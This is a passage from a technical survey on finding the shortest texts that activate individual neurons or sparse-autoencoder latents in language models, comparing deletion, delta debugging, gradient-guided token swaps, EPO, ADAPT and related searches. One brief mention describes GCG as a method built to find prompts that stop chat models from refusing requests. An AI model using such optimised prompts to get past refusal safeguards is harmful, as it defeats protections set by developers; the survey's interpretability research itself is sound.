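After finding one subset, the search removes those words for good and starts again on the rest, repeating until the remaining words are no longer sufficient. On the "charges" neuron, deleting any one of the four words first leaves the activation at 4.0. If the search breaks ties by deleting the leftmost word, it deletes "court", "of", "guilty" and "fraud" in that order, and rebuilding gives {guilty, fraud}. The remaining words, "court" and "of", still give 4.0, so a second round finds {court}. This takes 14 runs, only one fewer than testing every shorter context, but the saving grows very quickly as the text gets longer. In one beer review, Carter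 and colleagues found three separate sets of words, each enough for a network to predict a high aroma score.

The series can miss some minimal contexts because its sets can't overlap. For example, one neuron from the previous section needs "guilty" together with either "fraud" or "theft". The first round finds one of these pairs and removes it, including "guilty". The remaining text can't activate the neuron, so the search ends without finding the other pair. Carter and colleagues accept this because there could be too many overlapping sets to compute or read. Removing all the sets in their series together still always takes the output below the threshold.

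### Delta debugging

Testing words one by one is slow if a thousand of them are irrelevant. Software engineers have the same problem when a long input crashes a program and only a small part of it is to blame. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes a search called delta debugging that removes large pieces first. Adapted to a neuron, it works as follows:

1. Split the earlier words into two chunks.
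2. Test each chunk on its own. If one is sufficient, discard everything else and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, remove each chunk in turn and test the rest. If the rest is sufficient, discard that chunk and return to step 2 with the remaining chunks.
4. If nothing worked, split the text into twice as many chunks and return to step 2. Stop if every chunk is already a single word.

On the "charges" neuron, the first chunk is {court, guilty}, which is sufficient. The search splits it, tests {court}, and finishes after two runs. But this result depends on the order of the words. If "guilty" and "fraud" had been in the first half and "court" in the second, the search would have kept the first half and ended at {guilty, fraud}.

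If the neuron activates exactly when one particular word is present, delta debugging takes at most 2 log₂ n runs on a text of n words, or about 20 for 1,023 words. In the worst case it takes n² + 3n runs, or a little over a million. Either way, the result is what Zeller calls 1-minimal, meaning that deleting any one of the remaining words would stop the text from activating the neuron.

Zeller's cases show how far apart these two extremes are. Printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and the search reduced the page to one line in 57 tests. (The page contained several tags of the kind that caused the crash, but the search returned only one. Zeller suggests searching the rest of the page again for independent causes, much as Carter and colleagues do.) Another program, flex, crashed on a million random characters. The search reduced these to 2,122 in 494 tests, then needed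 more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. Someone studying thousands of neurons might reasonably stop before that last step and accept a few unnecessary words.

Zeller also found that a shortened input could crash a program for a different reason from the original. When the search had to keep the crash at the exact same place in the program, some of the shortened inputs were much longer than they had been without that requirement. A search on a polysemantic neuron carries the same risk. It could begin with a passage about trials and end with a fragment that activates the neuron through some unrelated feature, and the activation alone wouldn't show that the feature had changed.

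Researchers have since used delta debugging on neural networks. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) applied it to models that read program code. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) tested models that predict method names on about 350 shortened programs per input, and the prediction stayed the same for about 33 of them. Removing up to 90% of the tokens left the models' predictions and confidence almost unchanged.

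*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to image classifiers, removing internal units instead of parts of the input. If the units contribute independently to the output, it switches to a single pass and claims that the result is still 1-minimal. That claim can be false when some contributions are negative. Suppose three units contribute 3, 2 and −2, and the total has to reach 3. A pass in that order keeps the first two units and removes the third, which raises the total to 5, so the unit worth 2 is no longer necessary. A second pass fixes this, as it does for "only guilty".

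Tao and Xue save time by skipping some tests. If a text has already failed, monotonicity implies that any text made by deleting words from it will fail too. Their method estimates from past tests how well monotonicity holds, and the better it holds, the more often the method skips these tests. On program-shrinking benchmarks, it took 59% less processing time than one established tool and 22% less than another. The method should also work for neurons whose responses are mostly monotone, but skipping tests would be risky for a neuron like the "not only guilty" one.

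### Trying every combination, or a sample of them

Exhaustive search requires no assumptions about the neuron. It tests the pivot alone, then with each earlier word, then with each pair of earlier words, and so on, stopping at the first size that activates the neuron. The result is always a smallest context, and testing the remaining combinations of that size also finds any others of the same length.

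Exhaustive search is practical for contexts of one or two words. For n words, there are n(n + 1)/2 such contexts, which is exactly the number of runs that backward selection needs. With that many runs, a researcher can test them all and be certain of finding the smallest context if it has at most two words. Testing three-word contexts as well becomes impractical, since a passage with 1,023 earlier words has about 178 million triples.

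Random search fixes the number of words to keep, draws combinations of that size at random, and returns the best one. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) introduced Parallel Local Search for text classifiers. This method starts with a random combination, then repeatedly swaps a kept word for a dropped one, keeping the change only if the score improves. If it has already tried the new combination, it makes further swaps until it reaches an untried one. Ten of these searches run side by side, so one bad start matters less. They share a record of what they have tried, and each runs for 100 steps, for a total of 1,000 model runs.

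For a neuron, the score would be the activation at the pivot. Both methods need a fixed size, so a researcher looking for a minimal context would have to repeat the search at several sizes or trim the result with a deletion search.

| Search | Runs for n earlier words | Runs for n = 1,023 | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass deletion | n | 1,023 | no single word can go, if the response is monotone |
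| Backward selection, one subset | n(n + 1)/2 | 523,776 | no single word can go |
| Delta debugging | 2 log₂ n to n² + 3n | about 20 to 1,049,598 | no single word can go |
| Exhaustive, up to two words | 1 + n(n + 1)/2 | 523,777 | smallest, if two words are enough |
| Exhaustive, all sizes | up to 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰⁸ | smallest |
| Random or Parallel Local Search | chosen in advance | for example 1,000 per size | nothing |

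### How the searches compare on text classifiers

Hase and colleagues compared their search with several alternatives on six text classification datasets, using 500 test examples from each and ten separately trained copies of the language model BERT. Each method could make about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation, counting both forward passes and the backward passes that compute gradients. The search methods removed words by preventing the model from attending to them.

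The comparison uses two scores. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's confidence in its original answer when only the selected words stay, so lower is better, and a negative value means the model became more confident. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the selected words are removed, so higher is better. Each score is an average over four selection sizes, from 5% to 50% of the words. The methods choose separate sets of words for the two scores.

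These are the results, in percentage points, for SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and BoolQ, where it is to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage:

| Method | SNLI sufficiency | SNLI comprehensiveness | BoolQ sufficiency | BoolQ comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Search | −1.65 | 87.95 | −1.17 | 72.78 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 87.36 | −0.58 | 55.78 |
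| Ordered search | −1.45 | 87.78 | 0.09 | 51.59 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 82.18 | 2.15 | 52.02 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 55.72 | 11.98 | 29.87 |

LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly masked texts and selects the words with the largest weights. Ordered search computes the same weights with a quarter of its budget, then uses them to decide which combinations to test first. Anchors looks for words that keep the prediction the same when the other words change. Neither score measures quite this, which may partly explain Anchors' poor results.

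Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. The margin is tiny on SNLI, whose texts average about 24 tokens, and much larger for comprehensiveness on BoolQ, whose passages average about 120. This makes sense, because 1,000 random draws cover much more of the possibilities in a short text. On the shortest texts, from the film-review dataset SST-2, Hase and colleagues could compare the results with exhaustive search. Random search and Parallel Local Search both matched the best possible sufficiency to two decimal places. The advantage also depends on the budget. With 250 runs per explanation, Parallel Local Search no longer beat random search reliably, and LIME sometimes beat both. (All of the search methods report the score they optimised, which favours them over methods that optimise something else.)

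These results are for whole classifiers, and applying the ranking to neurons is an inference. A classifier's confidence often changes a little with each word, so a local search can use those changes to check whether it is getting closer. Some neurons' activations may not change gradually. Suppose a neuron responds only if three particular words out of 100 are all present. There are 161,700 ways to choose three words, and every wrong choice gives the same low activation. Parallel Local Search would have about a 0.6% chance of finding the right three in 1,000 runs, the same as random search, but one-pass deletion would find them in 100 runs.

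Hase and colleagues didn't include one-pass deletion or backward selection in their comparison. With 1,000 runs, backward selection could handle at most 44 words, too few for a typical BoolQ passage. But one-pass deletion would have needed well under 1,000 runs on most of the datasets.

De Cao and colleagues had objected that this approach removes too much. Their example is a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "more 8s", so a search can discard all the other digits, even though the model counts them. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, because the search found what the objective specified. That seems right, but the single 8 still isn't a good description of what the model does. The shortest text that activates a neuron is therefore not enough to show which words the neuron uses.

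### Why finding the smallest context is hard

The worst-case hardness mentioned earlier arises because a neural network can imitate any logical formula. Barceló and colleagues show how to do it with ReLU units. If every input is 0 or 1, the unit

max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1))

gives 1 only when all its inputs are 1, so it computes "and". The unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not". Every other logical operation is a combination of these two.

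Keeping or dropping a word can represent setting a variable in a logical formula to true or false. One can build a network whose output unit activates if the whole text is present, or if the kept words satisfy a chosen formula. Finding out whether any shorter text activates the unit then requires finding out whether the formula has a solution other than making every variable true. This is essentially the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it quickly for every formula. Bassan, Eliav and Gur also start from satisfiability in their proof for the case where a fixed value replaces each dropped input.

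Even a network with few layers can be hard in this sense. But these are worst-case results, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and training may rarely produce neurons that behave like difficult logic puzzles.

### Sufficient for one replacement, most replacements or all of them

So far, testing a context has meant running the model once with one removal rule. This doesn't show how the neuron would respond if other words filled the gaps. The stricter tests introduced earlier, in which the response must survive most or all replacements, require more computation for every context the search examines.

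Anchors (Ribeiro et al., 2018) applies the "most" option to classifiers. It samples many versions of a text that keep the selected words but change others, and estimates how often the prediction holds. It keeps several promising sets of words at once and draws more samples for those whose estimates are still uncertain. Suppose a researcher fills the gaps at random 100 times and the neuron passes every time. The researcher can then be 95% confident that it would pass for at least 97% of fillings drawn in the same way. This test takes 100 runs for one context, and the 97% figure would be different for fillings from another source.

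Sampling can't show that a context works for every filling, because a single failure disqualifies it and ten gaps with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about 10⁴⁷ fillings. For networks with hidden layers, Barceló and colleagues prove that checking one set against every filling is coNP-complete, so each step of the search now requires solving a hard problem. Finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and researchers widely believe that this class is harder than NP. Bassan, Eliav and Gur extend this result from yes-or-no inputs to continuous ones, and prove that the "most" version is NP^PP-hard, which is also probably harder than NP-complete.

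The strictest test has the advantage of always being monotone. Fixing another word can only rule out fillings that could cause a failure, so it never makes a sufficient set insufficient. One pass of deletion therefore always ends at a minimal set, meaning one with no smaller sufficient set inside it, though it may not be the smallest sufficient set in the text.

Recent work combines deletion with network verifiers, programs that try to prove that no input in a given range changes a network's output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the basic approach for classifiers, which is to delete one part of the input, use the verifier to check whether the remaining parts still guarantee the prediction, and repeat until nothing more can be deleted. The guarantee usually covers small numerical changes to the original input, which suits pixels or columns in a table but is much less suitable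 for words, because replacing "guilty" with "innocent" isn't a small numerical change.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues find the smallest sufficient set, but only for neural additive models. These models pass each input through its own small network and add up the results, so each input contributes separately. The method calculates how much harm changing each input could do and sorts the inputs from most harm to least. The smallest sufficient set comes from the top of this list, and a binary search finds how many inputs it needs. For 1,023 inputs, that search would take about ten checks. In their experiments, the method was faster than the usual deletion search and gave smaller sets.

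Neurons in a transformer don't have this additive structure, because attention and the layers after it let one word change the effect of another. A weaker property, supermodularity, doesn't seem to help either. A function is supermodular if adding a word helps at least as much when more of the other words are present, and greedy searches can have guarantees for such functions. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the "most replacements" test for a single input isn't supermodular, even when replacements are uniformly random. A version that averages over many inputs is, provided the inputs are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. The "charges" neuron isn't supermodular either, because adding "guilty" to "fraud charges" raises the activation by 3.5, but adding it when "court" is also there changes nothing.

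## What can replacing words show that deleting them cannot?

A deletion search can only return words from the passage. If the passage never mentions a conviction, the search can show that "guilty of fraud charges" is enough to activate the invented neuron, but not that "convicted of fraud charges" would work too. Learning that requires substituting the new word and running the model. Neuron to Graph does this on a small scale, with substitutes that DistilBERT suggests for one word at a time. Other methods can change every word, and most of them don't start from a corpus passage.

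### Preserving an activation or maximising it

Deletion is meant to preserve a neuron's activation, whereas most replacement searches look for the text of a given length that activates the neuron most. The two methods can therefore lead to quite different conclusions about the same neuron.

Replacement can also help with the first aim. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) try 32 substitutes at each position of a text and record both the smallest and the largest fall in activation. For example, the invented neuron's activation is 4.0 on "guilty of fraud charges". Suppose again that replacing "guilty" with "convicted", "accused" and "cleared" gives 3.6, 3.0 and 0.5. The smallest fall is 0.4 and the largest is 3.5. The activation therefore depends on the word in that position, but the word doesn't have to be "guilty". Deleting "guilty" also lowers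 the activation to 0.5, but it would do the same for a neuron that responded to no other word there.

A search for the maximum can reach texts that no corpus contains, but it says little about weaker responses. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Above an activation of 5, the cause is almost always a phrase of this kind. Many unrelated texts produce activations of up to 5, however, and a search that always climbs towards the maximum will tend to leave them behind. Pruning a corpus passage with an activation of 4 would at least show which of its words mattered. (A text that maximises an activation isn't a minimal context either. It can contain words that do nothing, and one would have to prune it to find out.)

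### Ranking swaps with a gradient

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so there are about 2.56 million ways to replace one token in a ten-token text. Testing each replacement would take a separate run of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of every replacement from one run forward through the model and one calculation backward through it.

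The method represents each token as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's table of token vectors gives the same result as looking the token up. A lookup has no derivative, but a multiplication does, so the backward calculation can find how fast the activation would change with every entry of every one-hot vector. If g(k, v) is that rate for token v at position k, the estimated effect of replacing token u with token v is

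change ≈ g(k, v) − g(k, u)

Ebrahimi and colleagues used the estimate to find small edits, mostly to single characters, that made a text classifier give wrong answers. They ranked edits by how much each would increase the classifier's error. For a neuron, the ranking uses the activation instead of the error.

The ranking is approximate because the gradient is the activation's slope at the current text, and a swap is a long step away from that text. Suppose "the" were replaced with "guilty" gradually, so that the model received a blend of the two words with a share s of "guilty". The gradient gives the slope at s = 0, but the new text is at s = 1. If the activation is 1 + 3s − 4s², the estimated change is +3 and the true change is −1. If it is 1 + 4s², the estimated change is 0 and the true change is +4.

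The gradient can also vanish, because a latent with the formula max(0, …) is zero on most texts, and there its gradient is usually zero for every token. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) maximises the residual stream's alignment with the latent's direction, a measure that still varies when the latent is inactive.

Even exact estimates for single swaps would miss words that activate a neuron only in combination, as "guilty" and "fraud" do for the invented neuron. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticizes HotFlip for this, using double negatives as the example.

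Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, measured how noisy the gradient's ranking of tokens is for sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B. For each of 50 latents, they took texts from earlier searches and tried swapping in tokens from the 1,024 ranked highest. A token near the bottom of that list was about as likely to raise the activation as one near the top, though the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. They also found that the ranking undervalues some tokens that would raise the activation, mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient is therefore good enough for making a shortlist, but a search still has to run the model on each candidate before accepting it.

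### Searching with blended words

Another method is to search over blends of words and convert the result into real words at the end. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried four versions of this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, using a pair of recurrent networks trained on image captions. One network predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. Most of the units they report on are output units, which are not neurons in the sense used here, but the search would be the same for neurons.

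The simplest version adjusts the vectors that represent the words, then replaces each with the nearest real word. The best vectors were far from any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest one (1 would mean the same direction). A second version adjusts the one-hot vectors instead, but their entries can become very large or negative. A third forces the entries at each position to be positive and sum to one, but the search can end at an even mixture of many words, which is unlike anything in the network's training data. All three did worse than searching the corpus.

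The fourth version, Gumbel-softmax, pushes each mixture towards a single word. If q is the current mixture at a position, the network receives

p = softmax((log q + noise) / τ)

where softmax turns scores into positive shares that sum to one, and fresh noise from a particular distribution (the Gumbel) makes the top-scoring word a random draw from q. The search lowers the temperature τ as it goes. With two words whose scores are 1 and 0 after adding the noise, τ = 1 gives a mixture of 73% and 27%, while τ = 0.1 gives the first word more than 99.99%. The search can follow smooth gradients early on and still end close to real text.

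This version produced higher activations than corpus search in every comparison. For the output unit that predicts the word "race", the best five words in the corpus were "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. Gumbel-softmax found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with 13.32 (the spelling comes from the model's vocabulary). Poerner and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing. Pruning the corpus example could not have shown this, because the example doesn't mention motorbikes and pruning only removes words. Pruning the new text would be a good next step, though, because high activation for the whole sequence doesn't prove that "motocycles" contributed to it.

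They also found that optimised texts for the visual network rarely contain words such as "a" and "and", although the best corpus texts contain them. Replacement adds less here, because deleting those words from the corpus texts would have tested directly whether the network needed them.

### Trading activation against fluency

Thompson and colleagues note that earlier attempts to use Gumbel-softmax on BERT had failed. Their own method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses real tokens throughout. It builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to find prompts that stop chat models from refusing requests. GCG repeatedly makes gradient-guided token swaps and keeps the best result, but it does not favour text that makes sense, and its output is usually gibberish.

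EPO adds a penalty for unlikely text. Its score for a text x is

score(x) = a(x) − λ · CE(x)

where a(x) is the activation and CE(x) is the text's cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens, with p the probability that a language model gave each token after reading the ones before it. Predictable text has low cross-entropy. Random 12-token stretches of Pythia's training data average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as reasonably normal.

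The weight λ decides how much activation the search will give up for a more natural text. These are the figures for two texts that EPO found for the "example" neuron, with the scores that follow from them:

| End of the text | Cross-entropy | Activation | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 | 8.1 | 1.6 |

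The odd text wins if λ is below about 0.4, and the natural one wins if it is above. No single weight suits every neuron, so EPO uses eight at once, between 0.1 and 10:

1. Start with eight texts of 12 random tokens.
2. For each text, use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text by replacing one token with a token from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants, and keep the one with the best score for each of the eight weights.

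The search repeats steps 2 to 4 three hundred times, testing 76,800 variants in about 200 seconds. Because it easily gets stuck, it discards all but one text every 30 rounds. It produces a series of texts, from natural ones with modest activations to strange ones with high activations. For one neuron in an early layer of Pythia-12B, the series runs from readable text with an activation just below zero to strings of fragments with an activation of 6.71.

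For the "example" neuron, 60 runs found triggers that a reader of corpus passages would probably have missed. The neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responds strongly to combinations such as "ie for example", which suggests to Thompson and colleagues that it detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. A deletion search would treat "ie" and "for example" as substitutes, each enough on its own. Seeing that they reinforce each other would require a text with both and a measure of how high the activation goes.

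The optimised texts also compared well with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of training data. Among texts with a cross-entropy of about 4, close to the training average, EPO's activations were 1 to 1.5 higher. But EPO did slightly worse than a scan of 100 million tokens when Thompson and colleagues searched for texts that matched random directions in the residual stream and kept EPO's texts below a cross-entropy of 6.

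Shabalin and colleagues applied EPO to latents in GPT-2 small and in an earlier Gemma model. In GPT-2 small, they found texts that activated latents more than anything in a corpus of about 3 million tokens, though a corpus that small is easier to beat. Corpus examples suggested that one Gemma latent responded to prohibitions, but the optimised texts were mostly about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first reading was wrong. They may be right, but the latent could also respond to both, and more strongly to meetings. Pruning the original passages would help to distinguish these explanations.

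### ADAPT

Thompson and colleagues, and later Cardoso and colleagues, found that GCG often gets stuck on a text that no single swap can improve. To avoid this, ADAPT first builds better starting texts with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising candidates and extends all of them at each step. Each candidate begins as a single token, and the search adds tokens that the language model predicts are likely to come next.

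ADAPT inserts tokens in the middle of the text as well as adding them at the end, because it measures the activation at the last token. If it only added tokens at the end, then for a latent that responds only to the word "foo", the search would keep adding another "foo" and never improve the words before it.

After this start, ADAPT changes the best texts for 25 rounds. In each round, it chooses with equal probability between making gradient-guided swaps and drawing replacements from the model's own predictions. It keeps the texts in three groups, each with its own guaranteed places, so that near-copies of one successful text can't take over. A fluency penalty starts close to zero and grows during the search, so texts can change freely at first.

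Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens they respond to, and how concentrated their activation is on single tokens. All the texts were around ten tokens long. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, than EPO on 78.6%, and than beam search without the later changes on 84.0%. GCG did better in early layers and beam search did slightly better in the last ones, which fits the idea that each can succeed where the other fails.

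### Optimised texts against corpus examples

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) set up a similar test that counts only reasonably fluent texts. The task is to activate 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They chose the latents by hand to include single words, topics, languages and styles. For each latent, they divide the new text's activation by the highest activation among the latent's corpus examples, so a result above 1 means the new text activates the latent more strongly than any of those examples. A method's score is its best result among texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, since texts below 3 often just repeat a word.

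They also added two versions of EPO that can change several words at once. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist shows the current texts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asks it to write similar ones. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens with the highest activations, plus some others chosen at random, and has a second language model rewrite the rest.

This table shows how often each method reached a higher activation than the best corpus example, and than texts that GPT-4o wrote after reading the corpus examples and a description of the latent:

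| Method | Beats corpus examples | Beats GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 98.7% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% |

These win rates probably cover only the 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, not all 205, because the appendix gives almost the same rates for those 102 alone. The average scores are less reliable than the win rates, since corpus examples reach 35 on one latent, which shouldn't be possible if scores are divided by the highest corpus activation.

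GPT-4o did poorly partly because it had no feedback. EPO measures the activation of every variant it makes, while GPT-4o wrote its texts without seeing how strongly they activated the latent. GPT-4o also depended on the description of the latent being right. For one latent, it followed a misleading description, while the EPO methods found that the latent mostly responds to the number "1". Another latent seemed from its corpus examples to respond to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past.

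ContextBench and ADAPT differ on which of the older methods is better. EPO beats GCG on 92.4% of latents in ContextBench, while GCG beats EPO on 63.2% in ADAPT's test. The fluency limits explain some of this, because most of GCG's texts fall outside them. But EPO also has the higher average in ContextBench when all texts count, so the limits can't be the whole reason. The other likely cause is the amount of searching. Graham and colleagues ran GCG with one text at a time for ContextBench, while Cardoso and colleagues ran six in parallel for ADAPT and took the best. GCG's results vary a lot between runs, so five extra attempts can make a large difference.

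### Does the text have to make sense?

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent texts are more likely to occur in real use, harder to detect, and more informative about the model's internal workings. Shabalin and colleagues similarly consider GCG's output less useful for understanding what a network detects, because it consists of random or glitchy tokens.

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty makes the texts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, judged texts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). For each latent, they saw one text from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT, in random order. The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. Among the unpenalised GCG texts, ratings correlated with activation (0.645), and texts that activated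 the latent more strongly than the best corpus example nearly always showed a recognisable pattern, even when they were gibberish.

This is good evidence that a nonsensical text can still contain the right trigger, but weaker evidence that fluency doesn't matter. The raters could see an explanation of the latent and its corpus examples, so they only had to recognise a known pattern in the text, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. The scale also gives its top mark only to texts that match the corpus examples, so a text that revealed a new kind of trigger would lose a point.

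The penalty may also have been too weak to make much difference. Thompson and colleagues warn that its weight has to suit the size of the activations. Most of the 60 latents came from the last three of the six layers in ADAPT's benchmark, and activations tend to be much larger in later layers. If a latent's activation is around 100, a fall in cross-entropy from 10 to 5 at λ = 1 raises the search's score by only 5 points, so the search only weakly favors text that makes sense. Cardoso and colleagues tried weights of up to 9 and found that higher weights lowered the activations, but the raters saw only text produced with λ = 1.

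ADAPT's texts received significantly higher ratings than both kinds of GCG text. ADAPT reaches higher activations and also builds its texts from words the language model expects, so either difference could explain the higher ratings.

Some of the disagreement is about aims. Someone looking for inputs that might trigger bad behaviour after a model's release has good reason to want natural text, whether or not it is easier to interpret, but someone who wants to know what a latent responds to may not mind if the trigger is surrounded by gibberish. Only Graham and colleagues' third claim, that fluent text reveals more, conflicts with the ADAPT ratings, and they didn't test it. They used human ratings to check that cross-entropy is a good measure of fluency, and found a rank correlation of 0.94.

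*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports a more direct test on image classifiers. People saw images that strongly activate one part of a network, then predicted which of two new photographs would also activate it. They were right 92% of the time after seeing real photographs and 82% after seeing optimised images, where guessing would give 50%. A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), used a counterfactual task and found the different kinds of image about equally helpful. Accuracy was 67% with optimised images and 60% with no images.

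These results favour natural examples, or at least give no reason to prefer optimised ones. But in the 2020 test, both the new images and the reference images that worked better were photographs, which may have made the match easier to spot. A fluent optimised text is also not a natural example, because it may read well and still be something nobody would write. We would learn much more about language models from running the same experiment with corpus passages, fluent optimised texts and gibberish than we do from the ratings.

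### Building up from short templates

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, avoid the long search by starting with very short texts. Their system, DAFI, is a language-model agent that writes, tests and revises explanations of latents. To collect evidence, it can put every token in the vocabulary into a short template and record which ones activate the latent. The shortest template is the marker that opens a text, followed by one token. For Gemma 2 2B, that makes 255,994 two-token texts, and the results of one scan can be used for every latent.

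If no token activates a latent on its own, the agent can add context. For one latent in layer 18, all 255,994 tokens gave an activation of zero. With "Despite" in front, 39 of them activated the latent, including "soundness" (9.75) and "flawless" (9.06). If "soundness" is the pivot, "Despite" is a minimal context for it, and DAFI found it by adding a word instead of cutting down a passage. But without an original passage, the cut-off for what counts as a response can't be half of the original activation, so the researcher has to choose another one.

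The scans can also find words that the usual examples lack. For another latent in the same layer, the word "the" dominated the 45 corpus examples on Neuronpedia. The scan found 22 activating tokens, none of which appeared in those examples. Some were run-together forms such as "InThe", and others were Italian words such as "Nella", meaning "in the". Pruning the 45 passages could not have revealed the Italian words.

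Liu and colleagues ran DAFI on 100 latents, once starting from the shortest template and once from Neuronpedia's corpus examples. The input score is high if texts that fit an explanation activate the latent and near-miss texts don't.

| Starting evidence | Input score before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Short template | 72.7% | 88.5% |
| Corpus examples | 82.1% | 91.4% |

The short template gained more from refinement than corpus examples did, but still finished lower. Very little of its gain can have come from further probing, since the agent asked for more scans on only five of the 100 latents. For the other 95, the agent improved the explanation by testing and rewriting it. The remaining gap is in coverage, since after refinement, texts that fitted the explanation activated the latent 84.8% of the time with the short template and 91.6% with corpus examples. The two were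 about equally good at rejecting near-miss texts. One would expect such a gap if some latents need more context than a single token provides.

For a single latent, the short template needs about 87% less text than the corpus scan behind Neuronpedia's examples. For all 100 latents, it needed 86% more text than the corpus scan, because each additional scan was useful only for the latent it was run for. Leaving two positions open instead of one would require scanning about 65 billion texts, which is impractical, so the agent has to guess a context word such as "Despite" before it can scan for the tokens that go with it.

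## What have minimal contexts revealed about what neurons read?

Some neurons in a language model respond to one token regardless of what comes before it. Others respond to a theme that runs through hundreds of tokens, so no short text represents what activates them. Most published cases fall between these two, and researchers seldom found them with a full search for minimal contexts. More often, they cut passages short, wrote test phrases by hand, or counted which tokens appeared when a neuron was active. All three methods can show that earlier words matter, but they differ in how well they identify those words.

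### A single token

If a neuron responds to a token whatever the context, the pivot passes the test alone and the minimal context is empty. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector if, across more than 5 million tokens of text, at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time when any of those tokens appeared. The second condition is much like a deletion test, because the neuron has to respond to the token even though the surrounding words change from one occurrence to the next.

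The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, or about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Each layer detects mostly different tokens from the layers below it, so the model has detectors for more than 10,000 tokens in total but no more than about 1,500 in any one layer. Many other neurons have no activating passage to prune. In some layers, over 70% of neurons never activated on a collection of more than 20 million tokens.

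Latents can depend just as heavily on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that 30% to 78% of the top-ranked candidates for reasoning latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset, got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens. This is a good reason to doubt that they detect reasoning, but it doesn't show that context is irrelevant to them. For example, a latent that activates on "charges" only after "court" would get all of its activation from "charges" but still depend on "court".

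The token may also be only part of a word. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested latents in Llama 3.1 8B against a language model's descriptions of them. One latent described as "references to coffee" responds to the token "coff", so it also activates on "coffin". Another, supposedly about Morocco, activates on "morsel" and "morals". Pruning passages about coffee would not have exposed the first mistake, because nothing in them suggests coffins.

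Pruning would have helped with a third latent, described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". The latent also activates on "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings, so deleting the hazards from a passage should leave the activation high. That would show that the description includes a context the latent doesn't need.

### A fixed phrase

Voita and colleagues found similar patterns for sequences of two and three tokens, with an even larger gap between big and small models. In the six-layer model that Foote and colleagues studied, several neurons respond to import statements, the lines of a program that load other code. Two neurons in layer 2 respond to the basic import syntax in Go and Python, and one in layer 4 responds to imports of common Python packages. Foote and colleagues suggest that a later neuron like this could combine several earlier neurons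 that each respond to a single package, but they didn't trace the connections.

Ronge and colleagues compared three coffee-related latents by giving the model single words and then the same words with a few neighbours.

| Layer / latent | Description | Word alone | Word with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 / 7546 | drinks, particularly wine and coffee | doesn't activate on "coffee" | activates after "cup of" or "drank", even if the next word is "poison" |
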